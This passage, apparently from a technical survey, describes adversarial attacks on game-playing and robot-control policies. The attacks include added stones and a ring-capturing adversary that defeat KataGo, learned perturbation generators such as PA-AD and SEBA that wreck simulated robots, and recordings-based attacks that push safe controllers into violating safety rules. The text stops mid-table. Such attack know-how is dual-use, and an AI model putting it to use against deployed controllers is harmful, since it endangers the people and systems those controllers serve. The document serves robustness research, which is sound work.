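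Some changes to a Go position preserve its meaning exactly, so no one needs to check whether they do. *TsuGO* (2026), a set of Go problems for testing language models, rotates and reflects the board, or swaps the colours along with the player to move. These changes can alter nearly every stone's position or colour, so they would be considered large if measured by the number of points altered.

### What counts as a mistake

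An attack on the value is meant to make the target program misjudge who is winning. For it to succeed, the target's value must be within 0.15 of the examiner's in the original position and differ from the examiner's by at least a threshold η in the perturbed one. Lan and colleagues mostly set η to 0.5 or 0.7.

An attack on the policy aims to make the target play a losing move. A change of move isn't enough, because a Go position can have several equally good moves. If the target plays *a* in the original position and *b* in the perturbed one, the attack succeeds when the examiner finds that

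- *a* costs at most 0.15 of the win rate in the original position
- *b* costs at least η in the perturbed position
- *a* would still be a good move in the perturbed position, costing at most 0.1
- *b* would already have been a bad move in the original position, costing at least η.

This is a stricter test than an action flip, and it largely avoids the problem that some flips do no harm. The last two conditions are meant to help a weaker player, whom Lan and colleagues call the verifier. Someone who can't judge *b* on its own may still see that *a* is far more important. The verifier only checks examples after the search.

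### Searching a game backwards

A single losing move can decide a game, so an attack on a game succeeds if it works at even one position. Lan and colleagues excluded useful moves, as well as positions that the examiner's network evaluated incorrectly without search, but an average game still had about 600,000 perturbed positions to test. Testing each with 800 simulations would take about 480 million network evaluations.

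The search starts at the end of the game and works backwards. If adding a stone at a given point would gain territory late in the game, it probably would have done so one move earlier too. Once the examiner has found a useful move, the search can therefore usually reuse that move in earlier positions without running the examiner again. The stone provably also gains territory one move earlier if the order of moves doesn't matter and the move played was the best one both with and without the extra stone.

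The other saving is to query the target before the examiner. For a value attack to succeed with η = 0.7, the target's value *v*(*s*′) must differ from *V*(*s*′) by at least 0.7, while *V*(*s*′) can differ from *V*(*s*) by at most 0.1. It follows that

|*v*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)| ≥ 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6

The examiner has already computed *V*(*s*). If it is 0.95, the attacker can discard every perturbed position to which the target gives a value above 0.35. Checking each position this way takes one network evaluation instead of 800. This removed more than 99% of the candidates. For policy attacks, the search first checks whether the target's new move was already bad in the original position.

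The full search was usually over 100 times faster than brute force when the target chose moves directly from its network, but the gain was much smaller when the target also searched. Against KataGo with 50 simulations, the policy attack needed an average of 89,512 evaluations by the target and 41,702 by the examiner. Brute force would have sent all 89,512 positions to the examiner, so the method could have saved only about half of the examiner's work.

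### From E1 to E11

In a position from a game AlphaGo Zero played against itself, Black is to move, and KataGo with 50 simulations correctly plays E1, which kills a group of white stones. Lan and colleagues then add stones at B19 and P1. Neither affects the fight, and E1 still kills the white group. But KataGo now plays E11 to save four black stones, giving up much more territory than it protects. Its network gives E1 such a low probability that 50 simulations aren't enough to show how good the move is.

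The added stones also push White's real last move, E3, further back in the record. When Lan and colleagues moved E3 back to the end of the record, KataGo's network found E1 without any search. They concluded that the programs rely too heavily on the latest move. To reduce this dependence, they averaged the network's move probabilities over two orderings of the same moves. One-stone policy attacks on KataGo's network then succeeded in 58% of games instead of 84%, and attacks with up to two stones in 89% instead of 100%.

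Part of the effect therefore comes from the game record rather than the stones on the board. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) object that the record is unrealistic because it implies that KataGo chose a poor move one turn earlier. In the example, Black would have had to waste a turn instead of playing E1, and White would then have had to waste one too. They add that an attacker who could force KataGo's moves might as well make it resign. This is a strong objection if the attacker wants to win a game, but it matters less to someone testing whether KataGo can handle any legal position.

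### How many games contained a mistake

Lan and colleagues attacked KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI on 99 games played by people and programs. The table shows the share of games in which adding one or two stones caused a mistake when the programs chose moves using only their networks.

| Program | Value, η = 0.5 | Value, η = 0.7 | Policy, η = 0.5 | Policy, η = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 100% | 94% | 92% | 82% |
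| Leela Zero | 98% | 84% | 97% | 93% |
| ELF OpenGo | 100% | 87% | 97% | 88% |
| CGI | 100% | 100% | 96% | 89% |

The success rate is above 90% for every program at the lower threshold, but not always at the higher one. These rates are per game, after a search through up to hundreds of thousands of positions, so they don't mean most added stones mislead the network. For KataGo at the lower threshold, the policy attack tested about 128,000 positions per game on average. KataGo, by far the strongest of the four programs, was the hardest to push into a losing move, but Leela Zero's value was harder to mislead than KataGo's.

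One-sided games were harder to attack. The one-stone policy attack failed every time in games between a strong version of KataGo and a much weaker one limited to five simulations. This makes sense because a player who is far ahead may not lose even after a poor move.

Lan and colleagues' attack also worked on NoGo, a related game, on a 9 × 9 board. The verifier was an older search program that had lost all 1,000 games against the target, but it could confirm policy mistakes in half of the 20 games tested.

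### What a short search corrects

To see how much tree search helps, Lan and colleagues attacked KataGo on 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games, with η set to 0.5. Running the search with one simulation is the same as using the network alone.

| Simulations | Value, one stone | Value, up to two | Policy, one stone | Policy, up to two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 89% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
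| 10 | 89% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 84% | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 53% | 58% | 21% | 68% |

According to the abstract, KataGo with 50 simulations can be made to play a losing move in 58% of games. In the detailed results, 58% is the success rate for value attacks, and policy attacks succeeded in 68% of games. There were only 19 games, so these rates correspond to 11 and 13 successes.

The one-stone policy attack worked more often at five simulations than at one, but its success rate fell to 21% at 50 simulations. Lan and colleagues show one mistake that KataGo-style search still made with 100 simulations, but they give no success rates beyond 50, so their results don't show whether a few hundred simulations would remove most of the mistakes. They justify the limit of 50 by arguing that good programs are already superhuman with that much search. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng,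 McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts KataGo's threshold for superhuman play slightly higher, at 64 simulations.

### What amateur players could confirm

Three amateur Go players, ranked from 2 kyu (a solid club player) to 5 dan (a strong amateur), checked 100 randomly chosen examples. After a short look at the board, they could confirm that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of the examples. They agreed about the other 10% after more thought and discussion.

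The amateurs also judged whether the new moves were mistakes, with the original move shown for comparison. They recognised all the mistakes by networks playing without search, but only 70% of those by programs that searched. According to the abstract, 90% of the examples led to an obviously inferior move, but in the study 90% is the figure for recognising meaningless stones.

The results support the claim that people can see many of these errors, but not the stronger claim that a beginner can. None of the three people was a beginner, and the comparison move gave them a large clue. The errors that remain after a search are also harder to see, because the search tends to rule out the most obvious ones.

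### An opponent that wins by legal moves

Lan and colleagues could find positions that KataGo misplays, but had no systematic way to reach them in a real game. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that leads KataGo into positions it misplays, using only legal moves. This attack does not alter KataGo's input, which is always the true board and move history.

The attacker has score access to a frozen copy of KataGo and trains a program, the adversary, by having it play against this copy. The adversary trains only on its own moves. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, instead of assuming that KataGo would play as the adversary does. Training starts against weaker versions of KataGo, because an untrained adversary would lose every game against the full-strength version and learn little.

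The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search, but only under a computer scoring rule that counts dead stones unless a player has captured them. Lan and colleagues objected that it would lose under normal human scoring. The objection doesn't apply to the next adversary, which Wang and colleagues trained after blocking KataGo from passing early.

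This cyclic adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million simulations per move, which take over an hour on good consumer hardware. The adversary loses to amateur players, so it must be exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo.

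Search helps much less against a ring than against added stones. One likely reason is that added stones mainly make the network overlook a good move, which search can find by trying it. With a ring, the network also misjudges the positions that follow, so searching further ahead produces more wrong values.

One member of Wang's team, a Go expert, learned to use the ring by studying the adversary's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online without a computer's help. The adversary transferred poorly to other programs, winning only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. An experienced player commenting on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* explains that the programs misjudge the same final positions, but the adversary has memorised move sequences that only work against KataGo.

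### Defences against the ring

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with such rings to start 0.08% of its training games. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a new network using 32 simulations. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same network using 4,096 simulations, still by capturing rings.

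Tseng and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first attack, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each.

| Defence | KataGo's simulations per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, network of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| More such positions, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
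| Transformer in place of KataGo's network | 65,536 | 78% |

In the nine-round defence, the adversary and KataGo took turns training against each other. The final KataGo network beat almost all earlier adversaries when it could search, but lost to new versions of the ring that would be no harder for a person to handle. A separate adversary was trained without access to any of the intermediate networks, using less than 5% of the defended network's training compute. It won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence made some attacks harder.

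KataGo's developer suspected that convolutional networks, which build up a view of the board from small patches, evaluate large groups by a local rule that fails for rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation with the transformer, which can compare distant points directly, but it was vulnerable too. They now suspect that self-play training is the cause, since a program that plays only against itself may never learn to build or attack rings.

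Ju, Wu and colleagues (*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, 2024) had more success with a network that alternates the two designs. They played 720 games from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The original adversary beat a purely convolutional network in 70.44% of the games and the mixed network in 23.91%. However, they didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network, and KataGo's own defence had also looked strong until someone trained a new adversary against it.

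Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against rings had not protected KataGo from a different kind of attack. Their "gift" adversary got the December 2023 network to give away two stones when the rule against repeating a position stopped it from safely taking one back. The adversary won 91% of games at 512 simulations, after training with 6% as much compute as KataGo.

KataGo's training project released strong new networks in March and April 2026. These experiments used only older networks, so the win rates above don't show how vulnerable the new ones are.

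## Simulated robots attacked by a trained perturbation generator

The program that beat KataGo by capturing rings of stones learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. An attacker can similarly train a program to perturb a victim policy's observations, rewarding the program whenever the victim loses reward. Researchers have tried this mostly on simulated robots. Their actions are continuous quantities, such as motor forces, so the success of an attack has to be measured by something other than whether an action flipped.

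### When there is no action to flip

The robots run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. At each step, the policy outputs one number for each joint, often between −1 and 1, which sets how hard the motor pushes and in which direction. Almost any perturbation changes these numbers a little, but the policy doesn't choose from a list of actions, so a perturbation can't make it switch from its first choice to its second.

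An attacker can instead try to move the action as far as possible. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, call this the maximal action difference attack (MAD). Many robot policies output a mean command μ for each joint and draw the actual command from a bell curve with spread σ around it. Among the observations within the budget, MAD looks for the ŝ that maximises

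Σ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ))² / σ²

where the sum runs over the joints. A deviation counts for more in a joint with a small spread. If two joints have spreads of 0.1 and 0.5, moving the first by 0.2 adds 4 to the sum, while moving the second by 0.5 adds only 1. The sum has its minimum at the clean observation, so its gradient there is zero and FGSM would have no direction to follow. The attacker therefore adds random noise to the gradient steps.

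An attacker can also try to force an action into a chosen interval, such as a command between 0.3 and 0.5 for one joint. This is the continuous counterpart of a targeted flip, and it gets harder as the interval narrows.

A large deviation can be as harmless as a flip, for instance when it moves a leg that is already in the air. Zhang and colleagues prove that the return can fall by at most a constant times the largest shift in the policy's action probabilities, measured from 0 to 1. With a discount factor γ, the constant is 2(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) times the largest reward. For γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, it is 19,802. The discounted return can't exceed 100 in that case, so the limit is informative only if the shift is below about 0.005. The limit also doesn't show that a large shift must do much harm.

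### The attacker's own learning problem

To describe attacks that last a whole episode, Zhang and colleagues define the state-adversarial decision process. Each step goes as follows:

1. The environment is in a state *s*.
2. The attacker sees *s* and picks an observation ŝ from *B*(*s*), the set of observations within the budget.
3. The policy sees only ŝ and chooses an action *a*.
4. The environment moves from the real state *s* to a new state *s*′ and pays a reward *r*.

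The victim policy is frozen, so the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. In this combined environment, the attacker's "action" is the choice of ŝ, and their reward is −*r*. The chance of reaching *s*′ is

Σₐ π(*a* | ŝ) · *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)

where π is the policy and *p* describes how the environment responds to an action. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and standard results about such problems apply to it. A best attack exists, it doesn't need to be random, and the same attack is the worst possible one from every state. The victim's value *V* under that attack satisfies

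*V*(*s*) = min over ŝ in *B*(*s*) of Σₐ π(*a* | ŝ) Σ *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) [*r* + γ*V*(*s*′)]

For a small environment, a computer can start with any guess for *V* and apply this equation repeatedly. Each application multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The argument assumes that the policy has stopped learning and acts only on its current observation.

In one example, an environment has three states, and the right action in each earns a reward of 1. With γ = 0.99, the best policy has a value of 100. An attacker who can replace the real state with any other can make this policy choose wrongly every time, reducing its value to 0. A policy that tosses a coin to choose its action has a value of 50 with or without the attacker, because its choice doesn't depend on the state it is shown.

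*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to attackers who can also alter the environment's state, the action or the reward. The attacker may choose any goal. For example, an attacker who wants the victim to imitate another policy gets a reward of 1 whenever the two policies' actions match. The attacker can learn the best attack by interacting with the victim, without knowing its policy or how the environment works.

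They prove that the number of interactions grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, which includes the number of possible states and observations. This guarantee has little practical value for images, because the number of possible 84 × 84 frames with 256 grey levels has about 17,000 digits.

### Steering towards the canal

Suppose a delivery robot drives along a canal path for two steps. Without perturbations, it drives straight down the middle. At each step, a perturbation within the budget can shift it by up to 0.6 metres to the left or 0.2 metres to the right. The lawn starts 0.5 metres left of the middle, and the canal starts 0.3 metres right of it. The robot receives a reward of 10 for a step that ends on the path, 6 for one that ends on the lawn, and −50 for one that ends in the canal.

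| First shift | Reward, step 1 | Step 2 if the attack stops | Step 2 under the worst attack | Total if attacked twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| 0.6 m left | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.2 m right | 10 | 10 | −50 | **−40** |

An attacker who wants either the largest change in the action or the lowest reward at the first step steers the robot left. The shift to the right is a third as large and doesn't lower the reward at first, but it brings the robot close enough to the edge for a second shift of 0.2 metres to push it in.

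Knowing the victim's Q-values wouldn't help here. They are calculated as if the policy acts undisturbed after the current step, so the shift to the left has a value of 12 and the shift to the right a value of 20. Working backwards with the equation for *V* avoids this mistake, because it takes the worst second step from each position and adds the reward from the first.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call an attack myopic if it doesn't plan ahead. They sort earlier attacks into four types and prove that each type can miss the strongest attack in some environments. One type uses Q-values and includes Robust Sarsa (Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which trains its own Q-function for the frozen policy. A penalty during training keeps the Q-values from jumping when the action changes slightly, because erratic Q-values would give the attacker a poor direction.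 Robust Sarsa is still myopic because its Q-values come from undisturbed play.

### Training the attacker

For most robots, no one can solve the equation for *V* exactly. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) therefore trains a neural network to attack. The network reads the true observation and outputs a perturbation, which the program clips to the budget and adds to the observation. The victim acts on the result. The attacking network's reward is the negative of the victim's, and PPO adjusts the attacking network's weights. The paper puts "optimal" in quotation marks because training may not find the best attack.

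This learned adversary trains on observations, perturbations, rewards and the observations that follow. It doesn't need the victim's weights or action scores, and it doesn't record the victim's actions. But the attacker must be able to run the victim in its environment for a long time, alter every observation and see every reward.

They also show that the weakness need not come from a neural network. In a small grid world, they attacked a policy that was stored as a lookup table and led straight to the goal. By making the agent's position appear one square away from the real one, the attacker could repeatedly send it into a trap.

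Sun and colleagues' method, PA-AD, uses a "director" to pick the action that the victim should take and an "actor" to compute a perturbation that brings the victim's action as close to it as the budget allows. The director learns by trial and error, but the actor uses gradients, so PA-AD needs access to the victim's weights as well as its rewards and environment. On the canal path, the director would have to learn that a slight turn to the right helps the attack later, and the actor would work out which sensor readings to change.

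The split makes the learning problem much smaller. In an Atari game, the director chooses among at most 18 actions, while the learned adversary chooses a change for each of thousands of pixels. Sun and colleagues prove that the best director, combined with a perfect actor, produces the strongest attack within the budget. In practice, their actor takes a single FGSM step, and a trained director may not be the best one.

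The table shows average returns over 50 episodes for policies trained with PPO. The policies' inputs are joint angles, speeds and similar values instead of images. The budget limits how much any one reading can change, measured after rescaling.

| Robot (inputs, budget) | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (11, 0.075) | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | **160** |
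| Walker (17, 0.05) | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | **804** |
| HalfCheetah (17, 0.15) | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | **−660** | −356 |
| Ant (111, 0.15) | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | **−2,580** |

The robots earn reward for moving forward. Robust Sarsa nearly brings HalfCheetah and Ant to a halt, while the learned adversary makes them move backwards. The learned adversary lowers reward more than MAD and Robust Sarsa do on all four robots, although both use the victim's weights.

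The comparison isn't entirely even. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 adversaries with different settings against each victim and reported the most damaging one, but they gave Robust Sarsa 30 attempts. Taking the best result is reasonable when testing a policy, because any successful attack reveals a real weakness, but an outside attacker might not be able to make so many attempts.

PA-AD is the stronger attack on three robots but not on HalfCheetah, although the abstract claims that it outperforms earlier attacks "universally". In theory, both methods would find the strongest attack if training were perfect. Each is weaker than the other on at least one robot, so neither found the strongest attack every time.

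In the same 2021 experiments, Zhang and colleagues also tested Inkawhich and colleagues' method of attacking through an imitator. They trained a copy of each victim on 100 recorded episodes and computed MAD perturbations on the copy. On Walker (2,786) and HalfCheetah (1,637), these did about as much damage as perturbations computed with the victim's real weights, but they did much less on Hopper (2,234) and Ant (3,668). On all four robots, an attack that planned ahead without the weights did more harm than a one-step attack that used them.

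On Atari games, the learned adversary hardly worked. Sun and colleagues trained it against DQN and A2C policies for as many steps as PA-AD. When each pixel could change by at most 0.0002, about a twentieth of a grey level, the learned adversary lowered a DQN's Pong score only from 21 to 20, while PA-AD lowered it to −21. In RoadRunner, with a limit of 0.0005, the return was 43,615 under the learned adversary and 0 under PA-AD. PA-AD did the most damage in all 13 pairings of game and victim.

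### A generator guided by predicted returns

*SEBA*'s attacker has the same limited access as the learned adversary but learns from images more efficiently. It can query a victim for its action but never sees the victim's weights or gradients. The victims are simulated robots that act on 84 × 84 colour images (21,168 numbers each). They were trained with DrQ-SAC, a method for continuous actions that shows the policy slightly altered copies of each image during training.

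The attack uses four networks:

- The generator reads the clean image and outputs a perturbation. The program clips it to 8/255 per value, or eight grey levels.
- The shadow critic predicts the victim's future reward from a perturbed image and the action that the victim took in response.
- The discriminator tells perturbed images from clean ones, as in Yu and Sun's attack.
- The world model learns to predict the next image and reward from earlier images and actions.

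The critic is trained like a DQN. If the victim receives the perturbed image *s*′, takes action *a* and receives reward *r*, the critic's prediction for *s*′ and *a* should equal *r* plus the discounted prediction for the next perturbed image and the victim's action there. *SEBA* trains the critic on perturbed images so that its predictions reflect the victim's rewards under attack. In the canal example, such a critic could learn that driving near the edge is dangerous, because its training data would include what the attacker does there.

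The generator then learns to minimise

−ln *D*(*s*′) + λ*Q*(*s*′, *a*)

where *D* is the discriminator's estimate that the image is clean and *Q* is the critic's prediction. The first term rewards images that pass as clean, and the second rewards low predicted returns. The experiments give them equal weight (λ = 1).

Training the critic and generator together was often unstable because each depends on the other, so training alternates between them. For 5,000 steps, the critic learns from the victim's behaviour while the generator stays fixed. For the next 5,000, the generator and discriminator learn while the critic stays fixed. This cycle repeats 20 times.

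It isn't obvious why the critic's gradient helps the generator. The attacker can't compute a gradient through the victim, so the formula treats the victim's action as given. But once the victim has acted, the perturbation has no further effect on the return, because the environment responds only to the real scene and the action. A perfect critic given the real scene would therefore provide the generator with a gradient of zero. The critic may instead learn which perturbed images tend to come before low returns, and the generator may then produce more images like them. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues raised a related objection to attacks that calculate an action's value at the perturbed observation instead of the real one.

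The world model reduces the time the attacker spends in the real environment. After each real step, it generates four imagined ones, so 160,000 real steps provide 800,000 in total. The victim must still choose an action at each imagined step, which is why *SEBA* reports 800,000 victim queries. The attacker therefore needs a copy of the policy that accepts generated images, as well as access to the environment.

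### From 859 to 1.6

The table shows average returns over ten random seeds, with a budget of 8/255 for every attack. Only PGD, MAD and PA-AD have access to the victim's weights. SimBA and Square Attack are the random searches described earlier.

| Task | No attack | PGD | MAD | PA-AD | SimBA | Square | Learned adversary | SEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 859 | 151 | 29 | 147 | 52 | 183 | 272 | **1.6** |
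| Walker Walk | 944 | 343 | 150 | 324 | 69 | 752 | 631 | **36** |
| Walker Run | 718 | 118 | 39 | 186 | 33 | 258 | 326 | **17** |
| Reacher Hard | 871 | 232 | 26 | 45 | 2.7 | 871 | 593 | **0.3** |
| Hopper Stand | 850 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 25 | 4.9 | 652 | 332 | **1.3** |

The policy's return is lowest under SEBA in every task, but in Hopper Stand the difference from MAD (1.25 against 1.32) is negligible given standard deviations of almost 4. The table has no row for random noise, but Square Attack's perturbations left the return in Reacher Hard unchanged, so at least in that task, not every perturbation of this size ruins the policy.

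Like SEBA, the learned adversary and PA-AD make no extra queries to the victim during an attack, but training each took 4 million environment steps and 4 million victim queries. That is 25 times as many steps and five times as many queries as SEBA.

*SEBA* also measures how much the perturbed images differ from clean ones, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that an image network extracts from the two sets. SEBA scores 62, SimBA 78 and PGD 109, where a lower score means the perturbed images are closer to the clean ones. FID doesn't measure whether a person watching the camera feed would notice the change.

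The next table shows the effect of removing one part of the method at a time.

| Version | Cheetah Run | Walker Walk | Reacher Hard | FID | Environment steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.6 | 36 | 0.3 | 62 | 160,000 |
| No discriminator | 3.2 | 23 | 0.3 | 97 | 160,000 |
| Critic trained on clean images | 19 | 118 | 13 | 61 | 160,000 |
| No world model | 0.2 | 36 | 0.0 | 64 | 800,000 |

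The discriminator mainly makes the images look cleaner, and the world model mainly reduces the number of environment steps needed. The attack becomes clearly weaker only when the critic is trained on clean images. Even then, the policy's return in Walker Walk is about a third of its return under PGD, so much of SEBA's advantage must come from something else.

### Access, objective or search

SimBA uses only the victim policy's outputs, yet it does more damage in four of the five tasks than PGD, which uses the policy's weights. Having the weights can't be a disadvantage, since an attacker who has them could ignore them and run SimBA. PGD must therefore be using them poorly.

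PGD's objective is probably part of the reason. PGD was designed for classifiers, where lowering the probability of the right label is a natural goal. MAD has the same access but was designed for continuous actions. In Cheetah Run, it reduces the return to 29, compared with 151 for PGD, with 11 queries per step instead of 20. SimBA may also succeed partly because it makes 20 times as many queries as PGD.

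A long-term objective doesn't guarantee a strong attack either. The learned adversary, PA-AD and SEBA are all designed to lower the total return, but in Cheetah Run the robot still earns 272 under the learned adversary and 147 under PA-AD, compared with 1.6 under SEBA. The learned adversary and SEBA both work without access to the policy's weights and differ mainly in how they search. The learned adversary tries out perturbations and reinforces those that precede low rewards, which gives it little information about any one of the perturbation's 21,168 numbers. SEBA trains its generator with a critic that provides a direction of change for every number at once.

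The results for PA-AD are harder to interpret. According to *SEBA*, PA-AD struggles because its policy must output a change for every pixel, and there are so many pixels. This description fits the learned adversary well, but Sun and colleagues designed PA-AD so that the director only has to pick an action. For the robot tasks, the experimenters adapted both methods to use SEBA's generator architecture. If the adapted PA-AD had to learn perturbations pixel by pixel, it lost the main advantage of its design, and its results in the table may understate how well it works.

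The Atari results fit this explanation. The victims there are Rainbow policies, which choose from a list of actions, as PA-AD's original version expects.

| Game | No attack | MAD | Learned adversary | SEBA | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 34 | 21 | 32 | 10 | **6** |
| Pong | 21 | 15 | 18 | 3 | **−21** |
| Alien | 8,858 | 3,364 | 7,400 | 982 | **443** |

PA-AD does the most damage in all three games. PA-AD and SEBA are close in Freeway, but in Pong the victim wins by three points under SEBA's attack and loses every point under PA-AD's. PA-AD has access to the victim's weights and queried the victim five times as often as SEBA during training, so the gap may reflect that access, the longer training or both. The learned adversary does little damage here, as in Sun and colleagues' Atari experiments.

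### Forcing a joint into a chosen range

*SEBA* also tests targeted attacks on the five robot tasks. In each, the attacker picks one joint and an interval 0.2 wide, a tenth of the full range from −1 to 1. A step counts as a success if the victim's command for that joint falls inside the interval.

| Task | Joint | Target interval | PGD | SEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 4 of 6 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 60.8% | 96.6% |
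| Walker Walk | 5 of 6 | −0.6 to −0.4 | 37.2% | 91.3% |
| Walker Run | 2 of 6 | −0.7 to −0.5 | 58.0% | 95.6% |
| Reacher Hard | 2 of 2 | 0.0 to 0.2 | 46.2% | 93.2% |
| Hopper Stand | 3 of 4 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 76.6% | 98.8% |

These rates are high, but the comparison doesn't show how often the command falls inside the interval without an attack. A robot standing still may hold a joint at nearly the same command for long periods, and if that command is already in the interval, the attacker barely needs to change it. SEBA's lead over PGD is better evidence that the generator steers the joint, at least in Walker Walk and Reacher Hard, where PGD succeeds less than half the time.

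Controlling one joint is also much easier than controlling the whole robot. If an attacker could put each of a robot's six joints into its own interval 95% of the time, and the failures were independent, all six would be in their intervals only 74% of the time. A single perturbation might not even be able to put all six there at once.

The targeted attack needn't harm the robot's performance either. Its stated objective is to raise the critic's predicted return while keeping the joint in the interval, whereas the untargeted attack aims to lower the return.

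### Practising on the victim

Needing fewer steps, as SEBA does, matters most to an attacker who has to practise on a real machine. For a robot that makes 20 decisions a second, 160,000 steps take a little over two hours, compared with almost 56 hours for 4 million. The attacker would spend that time making the robot fail, and would need to reset it after each fall. The difference matters less to an attacker who has a good simulator.

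Attackers also need a reward for every step. Simulators supply one, but a robot at work may not compute it. McMahan and colleagues' framework allows the attacker to substitute another reward, such as how little distance a delivery robot covers in each second of video. That would probably be enough for an attacker who only wants the robot to stop. However, SEBA's published results come from attackers who received the victim's exact reward.

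## Robot controllers attacked from recordings alone

SEBA's attacker had to query the victim policy 800,000 times before the attack was ready. An attacker who can't access a robot beforehand may still have recordings of it at work, because researchers release them to help others train safe controllers. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues use 20 recordings per controller to make controllers break their safety rules.

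Each recording is a full episode in which the controller did its task safely. For each step, it lists what the controller observed, what it did and what it observed next. In four of the five simulated tasks, the 20 episodes contain 6,000 steps. The attacker knows nothing else about the controller, including its weights and safety rules, and never queries it while preparing the attack.

The attacker needs more than the recordings, however. Before the attack, they need an environment that matches the victim's task and gives the same reward, where they train their own policy for 12,000 steps. During the attack, they must intercept every observation and send the victim an altered version.

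### Why safety cost is separate from reward

The victim policies were trained with safe reinforcement learning, which uses both a reward and a cost that counts violations of a safety rule. Training aims to maximize expected reward while keeping expected cost at or below a fixed limit.

Four of the tasks use simulated cars and drones from Bullet-Safety-Gym, and the fifth uses the driving simulator MetaDrive. Every step that breaks a task's limits counts as one safety violation. The limits are a boundary in CarCircle and DroneCircle, a corridor and a maximum speed in CarRun and DroneRun, and a maximum speed of 10 km/h in the MetaDrive task.

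A policy can break these rules without losing reward, so the return may not reveal the damage. On MetaDrive, the strongest attack raised the cost per episode from 0.01 to 11.93, while the return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. On DroneRun, a larger perturbation budget raised the return under attack from 829 to 964 and the cost from 8.68 to 256.14. A DroneRun episode has at most 300 steps, so at the larger budget the drone was breaking a rule at least 85% of the time.

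The total cost can also be misleading, because it is the violation rate multiplied by the number of steps completed. A drone that crashes after 50 steps has a total cost of at most 50, while one that spends the whole episode out of bounds reaches 300. In DroneCircle, raising the budget from 0.01 to 0.20 increased the violation rate from 0.092 to 0.264 per step, but the share of episodes that ended early also rose, from 4% to 94%. The total cost fell from 54.82 at a budget of 0.05 to 43.2 at 0.10. Fan and colleagues therefore report violation rates and early endings alongside total cost. On MetaDrive, a collision ends the episode and adds no cost.

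### From recordings to a perturbation

Since the attacker doesn't know the safety rules, they first have to infer what the victim avoids.

1. They run a learner policy in the matching environment and train a small network, the constraint score ĉ, to output −1 for observations from the recordings and +1 for observations from the learner's runs.
2. They train the learner to earn the task reward while avoiding observations with a positive score, then update the score. After two rounds, they freeze both networks. The learner is now the substitute policy π̂.
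3. They train a dynamics model *f* on the recordings to predict the next observation from the current one and the action.
4. At each step of the attack, they look for the perturbation δ within the budget that maximises ĉ(*f*(*o*, π̂(*o* + δ))), where *o* is the true observation. They take 25 PGD steps and send the result to the victim.

The score is trained to minimize squared error, so if the learner supplies a share *q* of the samples at some observation, the optimal score there is 2*q* − 1. An observation that the learner reaches nine times as often as the recorded expert therefore scores 0.8. The learner and the expert have the same reward function, so places that the learner visits much more often than the expert may well be unsafe. But the learner may also go there because it is less skilled, and the attacker has no safety labels to tell the two cases apart.

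For example, suppose a car is 0.10 metres right of the middle of a track. The substitute's steering command is −0.8 times the distance it observes, and the dynamics model predicts that the car will move sideways by half the command. Without an attack, the command is −0.08 and the car moves to 0.06. The score rises by 2 for every metre further right. Multiplying the slopes of the score, the dynamics model and the substitute gives 2 × 0.5 × (−0.8) = −0.8, so the attacker lowers the reading to raise the score. With a budget of 0.20, the reading becomes −0.10, and the policy steers right by 0.08, which moves the car to 0.14.

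The dynamics model always receives the true observation, because a false reading doesn't move the car. A perturbation can therefore raise the score only by changing the action, which avoids the problem with SEBA's critic. The attack predicts only one step ahead, but it can lead a vehicle gradually into danger if the score starts rising before the boundary, which might happen when the recordings rarely show the vehicle near the edge.

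### Usually worse than noise

Fan and colleagues attacked one victim policy per task, using three budgets for each. A budget limits how much the attack can change each sensor reading, in that reading's own units, so budgets aren't comparable between tasks.

| Task | Budgets | Cost, no attack | Cost, smallest budget | Cost, largest budget |
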